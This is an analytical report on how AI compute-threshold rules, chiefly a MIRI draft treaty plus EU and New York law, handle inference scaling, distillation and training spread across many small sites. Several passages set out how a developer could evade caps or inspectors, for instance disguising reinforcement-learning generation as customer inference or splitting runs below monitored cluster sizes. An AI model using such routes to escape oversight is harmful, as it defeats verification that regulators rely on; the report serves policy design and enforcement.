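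That row is also the most doubtful, since Ord says gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says the trade-off often spans only a few orders of magnitude, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says scores typically flatten as models think for longer. But better engineering can raise the plateau. According to Ord, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

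Newer models seem to fit the old exchange rate fairly well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

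*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the trade-off has no common exponent and changes with the task and the workload, so these rates are not constants.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to sample a model repeatedly should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual balance between the two would give. Halving the parameters and doubling the text leaves the training compute unchanged but halves the compute needed for each attempt. A firm could therefore design a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP for heavy use of inference afterwards, and a rule based only on total training compute would treat it like any other run.

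### Problems with checkable answers

According to Ord, extra inference helps most when a computer can verify the solution, as in programming and some mathematics. It also helps with tasks that take people a long time and a lot of methodical thought. A thousand drafts of an essay are less useful, because no program can reliably pick the best one. Extra inference suits some AI research, since a computer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a small model faster.

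Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

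Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, two and a half times as many as in the benchmark run. The total cost was over $220,000, about eleven times the benchmark run's roughly $20,000. The successful attempts at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the benchmark's $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no proof. The experiment gives only a rough idea of what a larger budget buys, because the harness also changed and luck played a part, since Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts each.

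Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. AI could evidently solve some problems that Astra had failed to solve weeks earlier. Without knowing what those proofs cost, readers of the list can't tell how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

### Better scores from a better harness

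ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games in which a model must work out the rules and goals for itself. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports same-day results for Astra under two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In the table, effort is the setting for how much the model reasons, and costs per run are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

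| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness affects scores separately from the budget. Changing it raised Astra's best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent while the cost fell by more than a quarter. Effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but hardly any under the Provider Adapter. Even under the Standard harness, the best score came at the lowest cost, perhaps because a model that thinks before each move wastes fewer moves.

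OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

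OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so the better harness mostly removed a handicap. The two results show how badly an inspector could underestimate a model by testing it with the wrong harness, though not that clever software can improve any model by this much. A limit on inference compute would not have prevented the gain either, because the better harness used less compute.

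### Cost per use and cost per model

Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment and inference during training. At deployment, extra inference raises the cost of every use. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would delay their effect on the economy. Stolen or openly published parameters also become somewhat less valuable, because whoever has them still has to pay for the inference. This expense is less of a safeguard when someone needs only a few good answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon. The cost per answer then matters little, and extra inference makes more models good enough for the purpose.

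A developer can also use extra inference during training to make a better model. The developer runs the existing model at length to produce strong answers, trains a new model to give similar answers directly, and repeats the cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead by running the network thousands of times, and after every 25,000 games the network was trained to imitate the moves the search chose. After 40 days, the network and search together had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network without search reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

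Ord is unsure whether the cycle would work as well for language models as for Go, which has clear rules and a definite winner. In October 2025 he had not seen any laboratory do it successfully. If it did work, the developer would run the inference once and benefit from it in every later use of the model. Under the MIRI draft, probably only the training steps would count towards the cap.

Ord has softened his view of how inference scaling affects regulation. In March 2025, he wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that rapid scaling of inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. He points out that models with a lot of training benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of compute behind them. This is a good defence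 of a threshold meant to identify the most capable models for scrutiny, but a much weaker defence of a cap, which is meant to keep every new model below some absolute level of capability.

### Proposals to regulate inference

The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked American order don't count the inference that a finished model uses. Ord notes, however, that the European code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. He also suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. This would catch more of the relevant models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count.

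*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes three additions to the European code. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, because a test at a lower one can miss what the model does in use. They would also keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk applications and show them to auditors on request.

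The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This is weak evidence for a trade between training and inference, because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute and R1's gains came partly from reinforcement learning. The proposal to test at the maximum budget is still sound. However, the declared budget would miss a lot because it applies to a single call, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an AI agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. Caparelli Piochi also acknowledges that the declaration works only where a provider controls the hardware, and that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

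These limitations matter more in a treaty, where the party running the model may be a government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but it rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The ratings suggest that states could adopt many of these methods at home fairly soon but could not yet use them to check on each other.

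### What the MIRI draft leaves open

Article IV of the MIRI draft limits only training, and none of the methods for using more inference change a model's parameters. Because existing models can stay in use, a firm would apply extra inference to the strongest one it could get, which might be far more capable than any new model it could train with 10^24 FLOP.

The draft is less clear about research on better inference methods. Article II(19) defines the methods used to create frontier models and excludes those that do not change the parameters, "such as prompting". Article VIII(1)(a) restricts improvements to "methods for training", which does not naturally cover a harness. Yet the commentary on Article VIII says the ban has to cover advances in the algorithms used in inference. The article's opening words might support this, because they restrict research that would materially advance towards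 superintelligence, and the list that follows only gives examples. The technical body could use the opening words to restrict work on search or long reasoning, but adding a phrase to paragraph 1(a) would give it a much stronger legal basis.

Even with that phrase, the clause would be hard to apply to harnesses. Thousands of firms routinely write software that manages a model's memory. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were existing features of OpenAI's products, so using them required no research. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. If a model improves its own harness during a task, there will be no one to question about it in the research interviews under Article IX.

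Scher and colleagues list better use of inference among the innovations that could threaten the agreement, and cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs. If a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take "more invasive measures". To check a training limit, inspectors need to know whether someone is making a new model, but to control dangerous inference they would have to know what people ask a model to do.

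### Telling inference from training

Article VII has a narrower purpose. Parties may keep running permitted models in declared facilities, so inspectors need a way to confirm that the chips are not training a new one. Paragraph 4(a) lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth and latency of the links between chips. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange corrections for billions of parameters, while a small group of chips can answer a question without exchanging much data with the rest. Scher and colleagues therefore expect that, with 2025 algorithms, slow links would allow inference but effectively prevent training.

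*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one version, in which each chip communicates at high speed only within a pod of, for example, 128 chips. The paper warns that changes in AI development could defeat such limits, and that strict ones might permit text but not images or video. A pod of that size is too large for the MIRI draft's lower limits. At the speed the drafters assume, 128 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in three months and the Strict Post-training Threshold in nine days.

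Paragraph 4(b) allows limits on how fast chips calculate and how fast they read from memory. Training usually keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, whereas text generation often has to wait for memory. A limit on arithmetic alone would therefore slow training more than inference. The limits on numerical precision in paragraph 4(c) separate AI from other computing, but they do not separate training from inference, because both can use the same number formats.

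Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and inference, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps only the best of every ten attempts, generation takes 20 operations for every six of learning, or 77 per cent of the total. The chips that generate the attempts don't need fast links to each other, because they send back text and scores and occasionally receive new parameters.

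An inspector who measures power and network traffic might therefore mistake most of such a run for serving customers. Article VII(1)(f) also lets inspectors rerun declared jobs to check whether the operator described them truthfully. A rerun can confirm that a chip generated a given text with a given model, but it can't show whether the text went to a customer or into training. Inspectors would have to track where the outputs go and watch for new parameters arriving at chips that supposedly run a fixed model.

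*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become too similar for this boundary to remain reliable. It mentions FlexHEG, a proposed secure device for AI chips that could prove a chip had not performed certain operations. If it worked, an operator could use it to show that the parameters had never changed. The design is at an early stage, so for now the draft would have to rely on inspectors at the site, and on switching off the chips if the inspectors could not give enough assurance.

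### Whether rate caps would help

The better the limits in Article VII separate inference from training, the less they restrict inference. The rate caps in Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* slow inference, but they are far too high to matter for a few hard problems. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a thousand-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Running at full rated speed, a cluster at the 10^19 FLOP/s limit of *A Narrow Path* could produce about 60 such answers a second, and one at Aguirre's limit about 600. Even a cluster just below the level at which *A Narrow Path* requires a licence could produce 54,000 a day.

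A developer who needs more compute can use several clusters. Independent attempts at a problem require no communication until someone collects the results, so they can run at many sites with almost no loss of efficiency. In a single long chain of reasoning, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chain can't be divided this way, but it also doesn't need a large cluster. The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and these have enough memory to run a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

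Rate caps would do more to limit how many AI systems can run at once. A company that wanted millions of copies, each reasoning at length, would soon reach the limit of one cluster and have to build others. Stopping it would require a limit on its total number of chips or on the world's supply. Article VI(7) of the MIRI draft comes closest by letting the Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips. Its purpose is to prevent a rapid breakout from the agreement, but it would also slow the growth of inference. Better software could still get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

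## From 2025: distillation from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student often ends up with much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of its size. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models trained on text from its R1 model, and all six scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mathematics competition. A compute cap counts the student's training, but whether it also counts the compute used for the teacher depends on how the treaty defines training.

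### Copying probabilities and copying text

In the older form of distillation, teacher and student read the same text. At each point in the text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training tells the student only which token really came next. In distillation the student sees the teacher's whole list. After "the cat sat on the", the teacher might give "mat" 40 per cent, "floor" 15 and "sofa" 10, so the student learns from one example that several continuations make sense. The computer adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

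loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two lists of probabilities agree.

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent of the teacher's compute to train. Meta trained the small and medium Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth. This form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so it suits developers who own the teacher or can download its parameters.

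In the other form, the teacher writes text. The developer has it answer many questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Each token carries less information than a full list of probabilities, but the developer needs only the words, which anyone can buy through a commercial service. The teacher can also write other training material. Epoch AI describes how the makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models write whole training environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

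### What the count leaves out

Distillation uses compute in three places: training the teacher, producing its outputs and training the student. Epoch AI observes that policies typically count only the last. The standard estimates, two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from it, show how much this can leave out. If the teacher writes k tokens for every one the developer keeps, and the student reads each kept token once, then

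compute for writing ÷ compute for learning = k × teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

Even if the developer keeps all the text the teacher model generates, generating it takes more compute than training the student on it when the teacher uses more than three times as many parameters per token as the student.

The table applies this to two students with 8 billion parameters each, both taught by R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. In the first case, DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 800,000 examples. The figures for this case assume 5,000 tokens per example, no discarded answers and two passes through the data. In the second, hypothetical case, a firm has R1 write all 20 trillion training tokens for a new model.

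| Use of compute | Llama 3.1 8B, 800,000 examples | New model, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Writing the text | 3 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Student's earlier training | 7 × 10^23 | none |
| Student's training on the text | 4 × 10^20 | 9.6 × 10^23 |

Training the new model took just under 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, but generating its training text took more than that. The new training for the Llama model used one twenty-sixth of the Monitored Threshold.

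Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, shows that the omission can matter in practice. Training its 14 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data (text written by models) took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Together they come to slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, so a new model like phi-4 would be legal under the MIRI draft but not under a version that counted data generation. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, because few models have relied so heavily on synthetic data.

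Epoch AI also leaves the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its estimates of training compute. Scher and colleagues used those estimates to compare their thresholds with existing models, so a treaty that counted data generation would need new estimates for those models.

### What students have learned from their teachers

DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning alone for its six students, without any reinforcement learning. It reported these scores on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

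| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

DeepSeek also tried to reach the same result without a teacher. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reported a similar comparison in May 2025 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation, with the student writing the text and the teacher supplying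 probabilities for each token, raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800 chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at full rated speed, the reinforcement learning would have used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the distillation about 6 × 10^21, so only the reinforcement learning would have needed approval under the MIRI draft.

Some student models need very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's AIME score rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 when they made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, a four-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold.

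The run was too short to teach the model mathematics from scratch. The Qwen model had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and the thousand examples probably taught it to use what it knew in long, careful solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 of their examples brought no substantial further gain. The result is therefore better evidence of how little compute it takes to draw out an existing model's abilities than of how much a new model could learn from a teacher.

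For *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a curve that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the teacher's error. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is usually a better use of the compute. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation is more efficient up to a point that depends on the student's size. Under a treaty that leaves today's models in use, developers would always have an existing teacher.

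### Where the gains stop

Distillation gives a small model only part of what its teacher can do. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gets 25. Busbridge and colleagues found that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student, because the student is too small to imitate it. With enough text, ordinary training produces as good a model as distillation does.

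The gains can also be narrow. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the results nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style. On tasks that the training examples did not cover, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Reasoning models have done better since, mainly in mathematics and programming. The s1 model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME but scored lower on GPQA Diamond, with 60 per cent against 73 per cent.

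A student can still outperform its teacher, at least on some tests. Microsoft reported that phi-4 scored 56 per cent on GPQA and 80 per cent on the MATH benchmark, against 51 and 75 for GPT-4o, which had generated much of phi-4's synthetic data. This can happen because developers can filter the teacher's answers. If a teacher solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check the answers, the developer can keep only the correct solution, so the student learns from work much better than the teacher's average. But a small model has little room for facts, however good its teacher. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, phi-4 answered only 3 per cent of the questions, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-4o.

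For a treaty against superintelligence, the main question is whether student models can keep surpassing their teachers. If they can't, distillation spreads the abilities of existing models to smaller ones without going much beyond them. If each student can teach a better one, as in the cycle Ord described for extra inference, a developer could make progress mostly through inference, which the cap doesn't count. Phi-4 is some evidence that a student can surpass its teacher once in subjects where answers can be checked, but not that this can be repeated.

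### Accusations against Chinese developers

A developer can distill a model without its owner's cooperation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. That April, a US House committee called this highly likely. OpenAI repeated the accusation to the committee in February 2026 and said DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

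DeepSeek responded to the original accusation in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on synthetic data from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model might therefore have learned from them indirectly.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Only Anthropic has documented these figures, and outsiders can't check them without its account records. The figures also don't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

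If the figures are right, a training threshold is poorly suited to this activity. Suppose the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and a firm used all of them to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. One pass would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the largest campaign anyone has alleged could end in a training run that needs no report under the MIRI draft.

### The treaty drafts

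The MIRI draft's definition of a training run does not appear to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate text for a student model, however much that is. The draft also leaves existing models available as teachers, and anyone who has downloaded one can obtain its output probabilities as well as its text.

Inspectors would have some control over distillation above the Monitored Threshold. States must submit their code and data, and the technical body may request any further documents, so it could ask which model generated each part of the data. The draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, which also gives the body good grounds to treat it as a technique that must be whitelisted. The body could, for example, approve synthetic data only from teacher models below a certain level.

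The inspectors would still have to recognise the data. A firm can reword a teacher's text or mix it with human writing, and the draft does not expressly require a record of where the text came from. Reading the data also may not reveal what a student will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if it started from the same base model as the teacher. The experiment tested preferences and does not show that difficult skills can spread the same way.

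Miotti's 2023 treaty would prevent more distillation because it would ban possessing or using the strongest teacher models. Copies of public models and the text they had already generated would still exist, however. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifying models, which would cover DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama, but it is less clear whether this would cover a new student model trained from scratch. Aguirre's broader definition of training compute would count the compute used to produce the teacher's text towards the student's total.

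### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distillation. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a model made "by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's training cost more than $5 million. Because the student was covered through its teacher, the state didn't need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's.

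The clause would not work well in a treaty. The $5 million minimum counted only the final training run, so money spent on the teacher's answers did not count toward it. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys about five times as much compute as the Strict Threshold. The student models from DeepSeek and the s1 experiment would have cost far less than the minimum.

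Its definition of distillation, a supervised technique that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, also had gaps. It did not cover a student as large as its teacher, or one that learned by reinforcement while the teacher graded its answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way, among other uses. The clause also did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model, because it applied only when the teacher met the 10^26 test. And the duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled a rival's model would have had none.

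Governor Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the "knowledge distillation prong" and copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data in its definitions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original clause will never apply to anyone.

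### The European count

The EU counts some of the compute that New York does not count. The AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

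A provider should count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the compute for discarded samples. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but must count the compute for all 100. The provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher model unless it copies the teacher's parameters into a new model. This distinction is easy to administer, but a developer can keep its count down by training a model to imitate the teacher's behavior instead of copying its parameters.

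Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. This is reasonable for developers that collect web pages, but it also lets one organisation generate and publish data that others can train on without counting the compute used to generate it. Some organisations already publish such data for reasons unrelated to avoiding limits. In February 2025, for example, Hugging Face released 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1.

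Before the guidelines appeared, Harned had described a related way around the Act, in which a company trains a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, keeps it off the European market, and sells a student trained with less. The guidelines leave this route open as far as the teacher's training is concerned. Harned points out that the Act's capability test could still cover the student. A treaty that relied on compute alone would have no such test.

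### How much of the teacher to count

A treaty could adopt the European rule, but it would help only when a student model needs a lot of data. For the hypothetical new model in the earlier table, counting the compute used to write the training data raises the total from 9.6 × 10^23 to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the Strict Threshold. For the Llama student, it changes the total by less than a thousandth. The rule would be reasonably enforceable when the dataset is large. Sixteen H100s would need about three years to write 20 trillion tokens with R1, even at the speed the drafters assume for training, so a firm would have to generate the data in a declared facility.

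Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put both students over the limit, since R1 alone is four times over it. It would do the same to nearly every other new model, because text from strong models is all over the web, as DeepSeek's reply to OpenAI illustrates. Counting only a proportional share of the teacher's compute wouldn't solve this, because s1 gained a great deal from a thousand examples. Epoch AI also warns that researchers poorly understand how much each use of compute contributes to capability, so any formula for the share would be largely arbitrary.

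New York's original approach avoids this calculation, and a treaty could close its gaps. The treaty could require approval for deliberately collecting outputs from a model above the Strict Threshold to train another general-purpose model, whatever the second model's size or training method. The word "deliberately" would exempt a developer whose training data includes web pages that happen to contain such outputs. The rule would be very hard to enforce on small clusters, and it would burden students and hobbyists who do harmless distillation. But anyone who secretly distilled a dangerous model would be breaching the treaty, so a whistleblower would have a violation to report.

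### Guarding the teacher or testing the student

Restricting access to strong models would address the problem earlier. Companies already limit what customers can copy. OpenAI, for instance, shows users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the original. Under a treaty, operators of declared facilities could identify large customers and report unusual bulk requests. Anthropic's account suggests this would be difficult even for a company with a strong commercial interest in preventing such copying. A request for a thousand solutions would hardly stand out.

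Access controls can't restrict models whose parameters are already public. Someone with 16 H100s, which have enough memory to run R1, could use it to generate 800,000 examples in about five hours at the drafters' assumed speed, or perhaps a couple of days in practice. The strongest models are still mostly private, and a treaty could forbid their owners to publish the parameters. This would be much easier to enforce than a limit on copying text, and it would keep the best teacher models available only through services that can refuse customers.

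Epoch AI recommends combining compute measures with broader evaluations of what models can do. Inspectors can test a student model without knowing how it was trained, because a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether the model learned it from people or from another model. But they can test only the models they know about, and nobody has to report the runs that train students with the least compute.

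## 2025 to 2026: training spread across sites and borders

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one building, which inspectors can find. A developer who could spread the run over dozens of small sites would be much harder to catch. The MIRI draft of November 2025 assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for this. MIRI amended the draft in April 2026, after one of its researchers concluded that these connections can be fast enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) sets out the full analysis.

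### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train one model on several groups of chips is to give each group a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. At every step, each group calculates a correction to the model's parameters. The groups then exchange their corrections, average them and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical.

For a model with 160 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 320 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, a normal speed in a modern data centre, carries that in about six seconds. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would take seven hours, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 80 years for communication alone.

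DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each group trains its copy alone for a number of steps. The groups then average the changes to their copies and continue from the same updated version. They can also compress what they send and save whatever the compression left out for the next exchange. In Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, the groups exchange the parameters in portions while the chips keep training. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, can use different types of chip in one run and keeps going when some of them fail.

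If the sites training the 160-billion-parameter model exchange updates every 19 steps and compress them 150-fold, each exchange is about two gigabytes. The household connection can send that in three minutes, or nine seconds per step.

Training this way wastes computation because the copies diverge between exchanges, and the average of two copies that have found different solutions can be worse than either. The waste grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger.

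### The largest public runs

In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is almost half the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, though less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The participants in the Covenant-72B run worked over the internet and did not have to trust one another.

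Rahman reports that Covenant's chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and that 146-fold compression did hardly any harm. The first figure measures how busy the chips were, not how much the model learned per operation. On that point, Rahman notes that Covenant matched Meta's Llama-2-70B after training on far fewer tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data and methods have improved since. To measure how much decentralisation reduced learning per operation, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in a single cluster.

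### Rahman's simulator

Rahman asked whether a well-funded developer could train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, without putting more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place. Rahman assumed that the sites had connections of 100 megabits per second with a delay of a tenth of a second, and that the authorities were actively looking for them.

The simulator takes the operations that the chips perform and discounts them twice:

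useful compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × χ

The first factor, η, accounts for the losses from training at separate sites. Infrequent exchanges cause a loss of 2 to 10 per cent, and compression causes a loss of about 1 per cent. Averaging many copies of the model causes a much larger loss, between 10 and 85 per cent. If the developer spreads one copy over several sites, compressing the data that passes between its layers adds a further loss.

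The second factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory at each site. A site that holds a full copy of the model can fit only a fairly small one, so the developer ends up training it on much more text than is efficient. Quality-adjusted compute is the compute an ordinary, well-balanced run would need to produce an equally good model.

Rahman lets each run last 740 days. He took the limit from an Epoch AI argument that a run should not go on so long that a rival could start later, with better technology and more money, and still finish first:

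longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of algorithms + growth of spending)

Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. At recent rates the answer is four and a half months. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, Rahman used rates under the treaty of 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for algorithms and 3 per cent for spending. That is a sober estimate of what the draft's research ban would achieve. At 50 per cent a year, algorithmic progress would use up the hundredfold margin between the Strict and Monitored Thresholds in about eleven years.

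The table shows the cheapest network he found for each target. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory.

| Target | Sites | Chips per site | Useful compute | Quality-adjusted | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | 2 | 16 H100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 16 GH200 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
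| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | 16 GH200 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 16 GH200 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
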